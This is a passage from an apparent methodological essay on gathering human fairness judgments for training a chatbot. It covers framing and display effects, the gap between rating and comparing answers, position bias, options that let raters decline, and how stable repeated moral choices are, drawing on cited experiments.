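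In one case, a model trained only on Race A was right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on Race B was right 78% of the time. Participants then rated the fairness of three systems trained on both groups. The first was right 88% of the time for both groups, and the second 83%. The third kept the original gap, with 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

When the separate models had equal accuracy, participants preferred the systems that treated both groups alike. When they had no information about the separate models, they preferred equal treatment at the higher accuracy. When the separate models differed by 10 percentage points, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. Its lead was statistically significant over equal treatment at the average accuracy, but less certain over equal treatment at the higher accuracy.

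In that last comparison, giving both groups 88% helps Race B without harming Race A, yet participants tended to think it was less fair than leaving Race B at 78%. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original accuracies as a reference point and judged each system by how far it departed from them. Participants may also have doubted that anyone could build the better system. They could defend keeping a gap that reflects a harder medical problem, but probably few would defend preferring the worse outcome if they believed both systems were possible.

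The cause of the gap mattered too. When the group with less data had the higher accuracy, a shortage of data couldn't explain the gap, and participants clearly favoured keeping it. When the group with more data had the higher accuracy, they had no significant preference among the three systems. This looks like a good reason for their judgments to differ, because a developer can fix uneven data collection.

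These findings don't tell us much about the general public, because the raters were unusually careful and technically minded. The researchers recruited mainly through a university's computer science department and online groups for data scientists. Of the 194 people who finished the survey, they excluded 109 for rushing, giving nearly identical ratings throughout or answering repeated questions inconsistently. Of the remaining 85, 52 rated their own knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint.

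A fact can also change what people object to without changing how much they object overall. Meyer and colleagues told participants that a second AI model was just as accurate as the first but reached different decisions about some people. As with the history of discrimination, the average fairness rating didn't change significantly, even though ratings moved in both directions. Ratings of whether the AI would make good and fair decisions fell by about 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the AI rose by about 0.13. Participants had already read a general explanation of such disagreements before their first ratings, which may have weakened the effect.

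### Text, charts and labels

Display effects are the clearest candidates for artefacts because the display can change while every fact stays the same. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues gave 1,326 Americans 48 choices between two investment models. One model paid men and women the same return, while the other paid one gender more but had a higher average return. For example, the fair model returned 50% to everyone, while the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women. Some participants read the returns as text and others saw them as bar charts.

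People chose the fairer model 49.8% of the time from text but only 34.8% of the time from bar charts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model trained on the choices made from text would score the two options almost equally, while one trained on the choices made from bar charts would score the biased option about 0.63 higher. The researchers had expected an effect in this direction because they thought written numbers would make it easier to work out the difference between men's and women's returns, and bar charts would draw attention to the tallest bar, which belonged to the biased model. Changing the orientation or colour of the charts made little difference.

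Participants' choices depended on their own gender and on whom the bias harmed, as well as on the display. Women chose the fairer model more often than men did. When the biased model paid their own gender less, women were willing to abandon it at a smaller gap than men were. A developer who tested the chart only with men, or only with a model biased against women, could therefore misjudge the size of the problem.

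These choices reflect more than fairness judgments, because participants were deciding where to invest and could recognise the bias in the chart but still prefer the higher average return. They tolerated more bias when investing for themselves than for a client. The experiment shows that display can change how much weight people give fairness in a decision, but a person asked directly which model was fairer might answer correctly from either version.

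Gaba and colleagues also cite a study by van Berkel and colleagues in which scatterplots led people to rate algorithms as less fair than text did. This is compatible with their own result, because a scatterplot may lower an algorithm's fairness rating by making unequal treatment visible, while a bar chart may distract people from it. The two studies don't show that text always produces fairer choices or more favourable ratings.

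Labels had an even stronger influence. People were less likely to choose a model the researchers had labelled as biased, even when it was the fairer one. Telling people that a model was biased mattered more than showing them its biased results. Participants had some reason to trust the label, since they might have assumed the researchers knew something they didn't. But a rater who later saw that the label was wrong would be unlikely to want to keep their judgment. Words such as "biased", "objective" or "discriminatory" give raters a conclusion the developer wanted them to reach for themselves.

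### Gains, losses and who decides

The preliminary survey by Meyer and colleagues included a similar surcharge and discount. Using AI to add an insurance surcharge for high-risk customers had a stakes score of 0.11, and using it to give low-risk customers a discount scored −0.40. The researchers didn't test this difference, and only about 44 people judged each use, so it could be noise. If the difference is real, the description changed how important the decision seemed. A developer who sorted cases by stakes would then put the two uses in different groups, even though they might describe the same pricing policy.

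A well-known survey of Canadians, published by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in 1986, gives stronger evidence. It described a company making a small profit in a community with high unemployment. When there was no inflation and the company cut wages by 7%, 62% of people called this unfair. When inflation was 12% and the company raised wages by 5%, only 22% did, though workers lost almost as much purchasing power. People judge such changes against a reference point. In their review of pricing research, Rasel and colleagues similarly note that customers compare a price with past prices, other people's prices or competitors' prices. A worker with fixed mortgage payments has some reason to prefer the 5% rise, since the payments don't grow with inflation. But that could hardly justify a difference of 40 percentage points, so the effect is probably partly reasonable and partly an artefact.

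Naming the decision-maker is harder to classify. Students whose lecturer said an AI had allocated their topics gave similar ratings to those who thought the lecturer had done it. People who imagined losing a dispute, however, rated an AI decision-maker as fairer than a manager. Yurrita and colleagues found that having a bank employee check uncertain loan decisions did not affect how fair the procedure seemed. They cite other research in which people thought humans were fairer at tasks that seemed to need human skills.

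People do care about human involvement when they compare procedures side by side, as the job seekers did with hiring systems. Meyer and colleagues asked what should happen when two equally accurate models disagreed, and participants picked a human expert in about 80% of the comparisons that included one. The preference was about 10 percentage points stronger for high-stakes uses.

A rater can reasonably care whether a human or software makes the decision, because a human can listen to an explanation and software may apply the rules more consistently. The case description should therefore state accurately who decides. A difference in ratings would be an artefact of wording only if two descriptions referred to the same arrangement, such as "an AI decides" and "a manager approves the AI's recommendation" where the manager approves everything without looking.

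### Does anyone keep the same criterion?

A developer could learn a fairness criterion from people's judgments about loans and use it for medicine if people applied the same criterion everywhere. In their main experiment, Srivastava and colleagues gave each participant up to 20 questions about predicting either crime or skin cancer. For each question, participants saw two equally accurate algorithms' predictions for ten people, along with the actual outcomes, and chose which algorithm was more discriminatory. A program selected the questions to find the criterion that best explained each participant's answers. A smaller version of the experiment removed equal selection rates from the candidate criteria and added others.

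| Criterion that clearly matched the answers | Crime (100 people) | Cancer (100) | Crime, smaller version (50) | Cancer, smaller version (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 80% | 73% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| Equal false-positive rates | Not listed | Not listed | 32% | 18% |
| Equal false-negative rates | 4% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Equal share of positive predictions that are wrong | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
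| None | 14% | 24% | 50% | 52% |

Each person judged only one scenario, so the experiment can't show who would have switched criteria, but the percentages do limit the share who would follow the same criterion in both. In the smaller version, equal false-positive rates was the only criterion that matched anyone in both scenarios, and it matched 18% of people in the cancer scenario. If the two groups represent the same population, at most 18% of people would follow one identifiable criterion in both. When the list includes equal selection rates, the same reasoning implies that between 53% and 73% would follow that criterion in both. These limits ignore sampling error, which is considerable with 50 people per scenario.

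So whether people seem consistent depends heavily on one criterion, equal selection rates. The display may have favored it, because participants could compare selection rates just by counting predictions, whereas every other criterion required checking the predictions against the outcomes. In a trial that calculated the measures for participants and listed them in a menu, equal selection rates matched the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer. Srivastava and colleagues regard their finding as robust to this change, but 9 of 20 is not a majority, and it is well below the 73% in the original cancer scenario. The smaller version, which left out equal selection rates, also used the menu, so the omission may not be the only reason its results were so scattered.

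A developer who wants to use one fairness metric in several fields should ask the same people about each field and compare each person's answers, not just the totals.

### Writing the cases

A case should contain the facts a responsible decision-maker would have, including what happens to people if the decision is wrong and whether they can get it reversed. "The tailor will lose his shop" is better than "this is a high-stakes decision", because raters can weigh the loss for themselves. If groups differ, the writer should name them and give the cause of the difference, or say that the cause is unknown. Otherwise each rater will assume their own explanation. Figures that can be stated positively or negatively should appear both ways, as in "the tailor repaid 60% of his loans and failed to repay 40%". The writer shouldn't call anyone or anything biased before the rater has judged the case.

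No author can remove every influence this way, so it also makes sense to write several versions of the case. The developer should decide in advance what it would mean if raters judged them differently.

| What changes | First version | Second version | If the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money to divide | $1,000 | $100,000 | Keep the difference and include the sum in the training data |
| Why the tailor missed payments | Illness | Gambling | Keep the difference and include the cause |
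| Form of the repayment record | Share repaid | Share not repaid | Treat it as an artefact |
| Display | Text | Bar chart | Treat it as an artefact |
| Price of risk | Surcharge | Discount | Ask other raters whether the two should get the same answer |

Stakes should vary within one task, as the sum of money does here. If the task changed too, from a loan to a cancer scan, the developer couldn't tell whether the stakes or the task caused a difference in judgments. The versions should also be combined at random, so that large loans don't always come with bar charts. Suppose 800 raters each judge one case, with two possible sums and two possible displays. Each of the four combinations gets 200 raters, but the comparison between sums and the comparison between displays can each use all 800, with 400 on each side. If raters split about evenly between two answers, the developer could estimate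 each effect to within about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as the 15-point gap between text and bar charts, but not a small one.

The developer should look at the results for each question as well as the average, and separately for groups that might react in opposite ways. Every row of data should record which version the rater saw, the order of the cases, and the exact question. Otherwise, nobody can later distinguish a rater who changed their mind from one who read a different description.

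## Rating, comparing or declining to choose

Raters who read the same description can reach opposite verdicts if some score each of the chatbot's answers separately and others choose between them. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, found such a reversal in judgments about dividing money. Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour over the revenue from a vacant lot between their houses, and judged possible settlements. One gave each of them $500, and another gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800.

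*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that 71% of participants rated the equal split higher when they saw one settlement at a time and rated how acceptable it was. When they saw the two together and said which was more acceptable, 75% chose the unequal one. A developer would conclude from the ratings alone that people will give up $100 to avoid getting less than a neighbour, but from the choices alone that they would rather have the money.

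Participants judged how acceptable the settlements were, not how fair, and they stood to gain from one of them. The reversal may therefore show a change in how much weight people gave to fairness rather than in what they thought was fair.

### Why a comparison changes the verdict

Hsee and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that some facts are hard to judge without a comparison. Someone who sees only the unequal settlement can't tell whether $600 is a good result for a vacant lot, but can easily see that the neighbour gets more. Seeing the settlements side by side makes it obvious that $600 is better than $500, so people give the amount more weight.

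In a test of this idea, 294 students rated a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given her score in an unfamiliar exam. Without any information about the exam, students gave an applicant with 1,100 points an average of 5.1 and one with 1,400 points an average of 5.8. When they knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3.

Telling people the range of values can also remove a reversal. In another experiment, students said how much they would pay for two CD players, one with better sound and one that held more discs. Students who saw only one player offered more for the one that held more discs ($256, against $212), but students who saw both offered more for the one with better sound ($228, against $204). When other students were told the best and worst sound ratings on the market, they offered more for the better sound whether they saw one player or both.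 Everyone answered by naming a price, so only the comparison could have caused the original reversal. In the neighbour experiment, people who saw one settlement rated it and people who saw two chose between them, so the form of answer may have contributed to the reversal.

Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni proposed a rival explanation for the cases that involve fairness. They suggested that people want equality but feel they should take the larger payoff, and that a side-by-side choice makes them do what they feel they should. Hsee and colleagues find this plausible but leave the question open. The answer matters to a developer because information about the range would fix a lack of context, but probably not a conflict between two motives.

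The loan case has a similar structure. If the repayment rates are the chance that each applicant repays, giving the baker the whole $10,000 has an expected loss of $1,000, and the proportional split has an expected loss of $2,200. A rater who sees only the split can't tell whether $2,200 is a lot, but can see that both applicants get something. A rater who sees both answers will notice that the split's expected loss is more than twice as large. A developer who wants separate ratings could add to the case that the expected loss is between $1,000 and $4,000 however the lender divides the money.

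When people compare options, they should give more weight to features that are hard to judge alone. These can include procedures, so comparison doesn't always make fairness matter less. Few people know whether one bias audit a year is good practice, but most would prefer it to none. This may partly explain why procedure mattered more to the job seekers, who compared hiring systems, than to the Mechanical Turk workers.

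### One explanation or four

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, came closer to testing this with fairness ratings. They wrote cases in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, or froze a bank account. They also wrote four styles of explanation:

- how strongly each fact about the person counted for or against them
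- what would have to change for the person to get a different result
- what happened with a similar customer in the past
- how often people of the same age, gender or occupation got each result

In one experiment, 325 people each judged 12 cases, all with the same style of explanation or all with none. The style made little difference, although it affected ratings of whether the computer had considered appropriate facts and, in the loan cases, whether the process was fair. In another experiment, 65 people read about someone turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each of which gave a different style of explanation. Here the style affected both ratings for loans and for insurance, and in the loan cases it also affected whether people thought the person deserved the result. Explanations that compared the person with a similar customer were rated worst, most consistently against explanations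 of what would have to change for the decision to be different.

Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see the same style repeatedly get used to it and attend to the case instead. But participants who see four styles also learn what the researchers are interested in, which may have encouraged them to find differences. The stories also differed, since being refused once is a different experience from being refused four times.

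The low ratings for the similar-customer explanation don't look like a mere artefact, because participants objected in interviews that one person's bad record is no reason to expect the same of another. Comparing explanations may have helped people notice a real objection that they overlooked when they saw this one alone.

The right format therefore depends on what the developer wants to know. Most applicants see one explanation from one lender, so separate ratings should better predict how they will react. A lender deciding which style to adopt should show raters several, because it needs to learn how the styles differ.

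### Converting scores into preferences

Scoring is cheaper than comparing, so a developer might collect a score for each answer and treat the higher-scoring one as preferred. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking annotators which answer they prefer. They collected quality scores from 1 to 7 for individual chatbot answers, as well as pairwise comparisons in which annotators could choose "equal". The table gives the results for 500 pairs.

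| Preference implied by the scores | Compared directly: equal | Compared directly: first answer | Compared directly: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The scores and the comparisons agreed on only 40.6% of pairs. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 33%, given how often each method gave each answer. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did the same tasks on about 42,000 pairs, its scores and comparisons agreed 42% of the time.

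Most of the disagreement involves ties, which makes it less alarming. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which isn't surprising when a 7-point scale forces many answers onto the same score. The two methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner.

People also disagree when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half an agreement when one side chose a winner and the other a tie. With ties counted the same way, the scores and the direct comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. These figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the 59.4% disagreement comes from ties and ordinary differences of opinion, and only part from the format.

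The feedback format probably has some effect of its own. In one example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but the dense answer got a low score for not following the instructions. The format may also affect which trained model seems better, because evaluators who made comparisons saw a larger advantage for the model trained on comparisons than evaluators who gave scores did.

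Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts score and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them (0.795 versus 0.697, where 1 means that all the experts rank the paintings identically). This was still true when the researchers used equal numbers of comparisons and scores. This could be because experts agree about which painting is better but use the scale differently, so that one expert's 3 is equal to another's 4.

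But comparing two paintings doesn't show whether the better one is any good. To put the rankings on a meaningful scale, Zhao and colleagues needed the scores on which experts agreed. The problem is more serious for fairness. A reward model trained only on comparisons learns which of two loan decisions is fairer, but not whether raters would have rejected both.

Agreement also doesn't prove that raters are judging the right thing. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open AI models as judges. They rewrote the answer a judge had liked less to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when it scored answers separately. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons,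 but gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time when scoring separately.

Separate scores may be less affected by irrelevant style partly because they are too coarse to register small differences, including relevant ones. These judges were also AI models, so people may be more or less easily distracted. Still, a developer who asks people to compare two equally fair answers should expect some of them to choose based on tone.

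Using AI raters doesn't avoid the problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that the preferences researchers get from language models depend on which model they use and how they ask, and it recommends checking those preferences against people's judgments.

### Changing only the question

Changing the question may change raters' responses, even when the two options and the way of answering stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. It loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People learned the scoring and then compared pairs of short paths. One path might collect a coin but lead away from the destination, while the other heads straight for it without gaining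 any points yet.

Three groups of nine people answered different questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect, moving people's choices towards the path with more points so far. The question about decision-making moved choices towards the path with fewer mistakes, but not significantly. The researchers then trained reward models on the answers. Models trained on answers to either specific question led to near-perfect play more often than those trained on answers to the neutral one, although the researchers judged this from graphs without a statistical test.

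Changing the question raters are asked could be useful, because every training algorithm assumes something about what raters are comparing, and the question may be easier to change than the algorithm. Teaching people how to compare paths had a larger effect, but the harder of the two lessons didn't carry over to a new game, perhaps because people were tired by then.

In a further experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, and asked 10 people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question was meant to make people think about where the vehicle would end up. It had no significant effect on that, but it significantly moved people towards judging the quality of the decisions, which a different question was meant to do. With so few people and several tests, this may have been chance. If it wasn't, researchers can't be sure how raters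 will interpret even a carefully worded question.

A developer could ask raters "Which answer gives the applicants fairer shares?" or "Which answer shows a fairer way to decide?" These questions roughly correspond to distributive and procedural fairness. If the developer asks only "Which answer is fairer?", each rater has to choose which kind of fairness to judge.

But the method is harder to justify for fairness than for a game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew the correct scoring, so they could check whether a new question produced a better reward model, but nobody has a correct score for the loan. The researchers also aim to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. That distinction is clear when people have just learned a scoring system, but if a rater forms a preference while answering, the question may help to create it. A developer should therefore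 choose the question for its meaning, before seeing which answer it favours, and test a few paraphrases to find out whether small changes in wording affect the answers.

### Order and position

Hsee and colleagues note that people who rate options one after another may remember an earlier option and compare the next one with it, so their ratings are not truly separate judgments. A $4,000 loan for the tailor may look generous after a case in which he got nothing, but stingy after one in which he got half. Only the first case each rater sees is free of this influence, so the developer can measure the effect of order by comparing ratings of the same case from raters who saw it first and raters who saw it later.

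An answer's position on the screen also affects how many votes it gets. Suppose 10 of 100 raters always click on the left, and the other 90 prefer the split to the baker by 60% to 40%. The split gets 64 votes if it is on the left and 54 if it is on the right. Showing it on each side half the time gives an average of 59, which removes most of the error but still slightly understates the raters' preference. The developer can also tell from the 10-vote gap how many people clicked without reading, but only if they recorded where each answer appeared.

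Position can have a large effect on AI judges. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of one analysis partly because position influenced them so strongly. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. GPT-3.5 had ties in 47.1% of comparisons, against 30.9% for people. Some of the model's ties must be due to position rather than a judgment that the answers were equally good, but the final label is the same in both cases.

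### What people do when they can decline

Many rating forms require a choice, on the assumption that people who see no difference will choose at random and their choices will cancel out. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested this assumption by asking participants which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants knew each patient's age, weekly alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In the first study, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 cases, while 62 others could also choose to flip a coin.

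| Votes | Had to choose | Could flip a coin |
|---|---|---|
| For the more popular patient | 751 | 581 |
| For the less popular patient | 149 | 74 |
| For a coin flip | Not offered | 275 |

People who could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient did so for about 30% of their votes. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient got 83% of the votes. In the group that could flip a coin, the figure was 89% if we ignore the flips and 77% if we count each flip as half a vote for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues found that both figures differed significantly from 83%. Their test seems to treat the votes as independent, although each person cast 15 of them, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

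If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin-flip answers would have gone to the more popular patient if people had been forced to choose. So the people who chose the coin apparently leaned toward one patient, but didn't think that was a good enough reason to decide who got the kidney. A forced choice would have recorded their leaning but not their reluctance to act on it.

This affects training. If all the votes concerned a single pair, the Bradley–Terry model would put the patients' scores 1.6 apart using the forced choices, 2.1 apart ignoring the coin flips, and 1.2 apart counting each flip as half a vote for each patient. The usual training rule can't use ties, so developers often drop them, as Bansal and colleagues did when they trained on comparisons. Dropping ties makes the preference look stronger than it is across the whole group of raters.

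McElfresh and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. When the patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker. When people could flip a coin instead, most did. A model trained on the forced choices would learn that one drink a week should decide who gets a kidney, which most of these people did not believe.

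One way to keep the coin flips is to give them a score of their own. In the simplest version, d is the difference between the two patients' scores and λ is how attractive the person finds the coin:

P(flip a coin) = exp(λ) / (exp(λ) + exp(d) + exp(−d))

If λ is 1, someone who sees no difference between the patients flips the coin 58% of the time, and someone who sees a difference of 2 does so 27% of the time.

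This formula assumes that people flip a coin because the patients seem alike, but they may have other reasons. In a second study, each participant made 40 choices, and the researchers tested several explanations on the 106 people who used the coin at least once. Similarity fitted best for 29 of them. For 22, the best explanation was that both patients seemed deserving, and for eight it was that neither did. A neural network, which doesn't explain the choices, fitted best for another 30. These counts are rough, because the researchers fitted the formulas to only 20 answers per person and several fitted almost equally well, but they make it unlikely that every coin flip means the same thing.

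A form for fairness judgments should offer more than one way to decline, because "equally fair", "both unfair", "I can't tell" and "leave it to chance" have different consequences for a developer. If many raters say that both loan decisions are unfair, the chatbot needs a third answer. If they can't tell, the case may need more facts. If they want to leave it to chance, the best answer may be a lottery, or a reply that declines to rank the applicants.

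Raters may use these options to avoid effort. A developer can reduce this risk by asking people who decline which way they lean, which also preserves the information a forced choice would have given.

A tie option can also show that a disagreement is mild. In a test described in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained annotators and members of the public compared the same 209 pairs of answers and could mark the two answers as equally good. The groups agreed on 70% of pairs and made opposite choices on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group preferred an answer and the other marked a tie. Without the tie option, some of these pairs would have been recorded as opposite choices.

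Raters can report weak preferences too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to the method, describes comparison scales with five or eight points, which let people show how much better one answer is. In some of the data analysed in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), raters combine rating and comparing by reviewing both answers and then scoring each from 1 to 5. A difference of one point counts as a slight preference and a larger one as a strong preference. Because raters have seen both answers, they can judge facts that are hard to assess from one answer alone, and their scores show whether either answer is acceptable.

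### Choosing a format

| Format | What it measures | Known distortion | Cost | When to use it for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score one answer alone | How fair it seems with nothing beside it | Raters neglect facts that need a comparison and use the scale differently | Lowest | To predict reactions to a single decision |
| Choose one of two | Which way raters lean | Style, position or a trivial difference can decide the vote | High if there are many answers | When someone really must choose |
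| Compare by degree, with ways to decline | Direction and strength of preference, and reluctance to choose | Raters decline for different reasons, including to save effort | Slightly more time per pair | For most training data about contested cases |
| See both, then score each | Which is fairer, and whether either is fair enough | Each score depends on the other answer | Two scores per pair | When both answers may be unfair |

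Comparing items can take far more judgments than rating them. For each quality they judged, Zhao and colleagues' experts gave 50 scores but made 612 comparisons, which covered only half of the possible pairs. A chatbot developer who needs to compare only two answers to each request avoids most of this extra work.

Before collecting all the feedback in one format, the developer could run a pilot in which a random half of the raters use a different format. If the split scores higher when people rate each answer alone, but loses when they compare it with giving the baker everything, adding more raters won't resolve the disagreement. The developer has to decide whether the chatbot should follow the judgment of someone who sees only its answer or of someone who also knows the alternative.

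## Measuring whether the same person gives the same answer

A 60-to-40 vote for splitting the loan could mean that raters firmly disagree or that most of them are wavering. Recruiting more raters won't show which is true, so the developer has to ask the same people again.

Developers rarely check whether the same person gives the same answer twice. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and noted that teams often rely on agreement between different annotators as their main sign of quality. Ghafouri and colleagues had to choose their datasets carefully, because in the most widely used ones the same person seldom rates the same output twice.

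### Three tests

A developer can show a rater the same case again later, describe it in different words, or swap the positions of the two answers.

| What changes | What a different answer may reveal | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the time | No settled view, a lapse of attention or a change of mind | Raters who remember their earlier answer may repeat it |
| The wording | A framing effect | The two versions may not mean the same thing |
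| The position of the answers | A habit of clicking on one side | Raters change some answers even when nothing moves |

The tests work best together. Suppose 10 of 100 raters always click on the left, and the other 90 contradict themselves on 24% of repeated cases regardless of the order. If the answers stay in place, the left-clickers look perfectly consistent, and about 22% of all repeated pairs conflict. If the answers swap sides, the left-clickers contradict themselves every time, and about 32% conflict. The 10-point difference is the share of raters who always click on the left. The wording test also needs to be compared with repeats where nothing changes, since some raters would change their answers even with the same wording.

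None of these tests detects a rater who consistently misreads "fair", or one who always sides with bakers. Harvey and colleagues distinguish reliability (whether a measurement can be repeated) from validity (whether it is correct). They warn that annotators can also agree because they share a misunderstanding of the concept. To find out what raters mean by "fair", the developer can ask them to explain a few answers, or include a case in which the baker has repaid every loan and the tailor none. A rater who still wants equal shares is probably not judging what each applicant has earned.

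Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes a check that doesn't require asking raters the same question twice. Repeated questions cost money, and raters may be tired when they answer them. The check instead looks for circular preferences, such as choosing the split over giving the baker everything, giving the baker everything over a lottery, and the lottery over the split. But a rater who answers at random avoids a circle 48% of the time if ties are allowed and 75% of the time if they are not, so the check needs many sets of three options. Amidei also considers it less suitable for vague criteria, because a rater may judge each pair on a different aspect. Fairness is vague enough that a rater could give the circular answers above by judging the first pair on need, the second on merit, and the third on equal chances.

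### Kidney choices over two weeks

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of repeated moral choices. Participants read about two fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs in each session and could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session. The researchers expected people to disagree about three of these and agree about the other three. They shuffled the order of the facts and randomly swapped the patients' positions, which made the repeats harder to recognise.

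Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies. In the smaller one, participants saw four facts about each patient, such as past crimes and number of children, and the analysis included 19 people. In the larger one, participants saw five facts about each patient and were shown each repeated pair twice per session, and the analysis included 52 people. The researchers left out anyone who answered fewer than half of the 600 questions, and every session in which someone failed an attention check. Participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

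Response stability is how often a person gives their own most frequent answer. Someone who chooses the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. These are the averages in the larger study:

| Repeated pair | Votes for the more popular patient | Response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial, first | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial, second | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial, third | 99.5% | 99.4% |
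| Controversial, first | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial, second | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial, third | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People departed from their usual answer about 12% to 14% of the time on the controversial pairs, and hardly ever on the others. In the smaller study, only one pair was controversial, and its rate was about 10%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, but its tables don't go above 14%.

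Participants differed widely in how consistent they were, which the averages don't show. On each controversial pair, between 15 and 23 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time, while three or four chose each patient about half the time. Only five participants were consistent on all six pairs.

On the pair that split the vote 53% to 47%, participants' average stability was 86%. It would have been only about 60% if they had all been equally undecided, so the even split came mostly from people who steadily disagreed with each other. Repeats are useful because a survey that asked only once could not have distinguished this steady disagreement from shared indecision.

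In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a similar experiment with eight facts per patient and up to five sessions. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and found that participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. The larger sample makes the original result more convincing. However, two-thirds of the people who passed the attention checks completed too few sessions to be included, and those who kept coming back may have been unusually conscientious.

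Choosing which stranger should get a scarce kidney is close to judging fairness, but participants did not say which choice was fair. They also had nothing to gain. Boerstler and colleagues point out that doctors or kidney patients might change their answers more or less often, or for different reasons.

### Close calls and slow answers

Boerstler and colleagues examined three possible causes of instability, starting with haste. On all three controversial pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On the second pair, for example, unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for usual ones. Across participants, slowness was weakly linked to instability in the larger study and not linked to it in the smaller one. Neither study found that quick answers were less stable.

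The number of facts to compare didn't explain the instability either. The patients in one uncontroversial pair differed in all five facts, just like those in the controversial pairs, and people's answers were still 99% stable.

The best-supported explanation was that some decisions were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each fact, then used those weights to score each patient. On controversial pairs, people were less stable when the two scores were close, with a correlation of 0.54 between stability and the difference in scores. This result is partly circular because the estimates included the answers to the repeated pairs, and wavering on a pair pulls its two scores together. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from the other pairs, and still found that people wavered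 more on close calls.

People's answers are least stable on close calls, but a developer can't leave these out because they reveal how a rater makes trade-offs. If a rater always prefers a patient who has the advantage on every count, the developer learns nothing about how that rater weighs years of life against dependents.

Boerstler and colleagues also examined whether people's overall priorities changed. They trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, predictions matched for 79.6% of pairs when the models were of the same person in different sessions, and for 73.4% when they were of different people. This suggests that people may agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers.

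The comparison is uneven, however, because the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare a person's own sessions were each trained on just one. One session has only about 60 answers, which makes those models less accurate. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models from different sessions still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. So roughly 11 of the 20 points of disagreement could come from too little data. The other nine don't necessarily mean that people adopted new rules, because someone with fixed priorities who hesitated over close decisions would also produce models that disagreed.

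Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of answering 60 questions at a time. A developer would want to keep changes that came from reflection and discard those that came from fatigue, but the choices alone don't show which occurred. Asking people at the end why they changed an answer might help, although they could invent a reason.

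### Four explanations for an inconsistent rating

Ghafouri and colleagues study ratings of quality and harm rather than fairness, but their classification could apply to any judgment. They add two categories to non-attitudes and constructed preferences. A measurement artefact is an answer that reflects a problem with the task, such as a confusing scale or a rater who didn't read the reply. A genuine preference reflects a real view, even if the person hasn't fully settled on it.

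They tried the classification on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. The average difference was 35 points.

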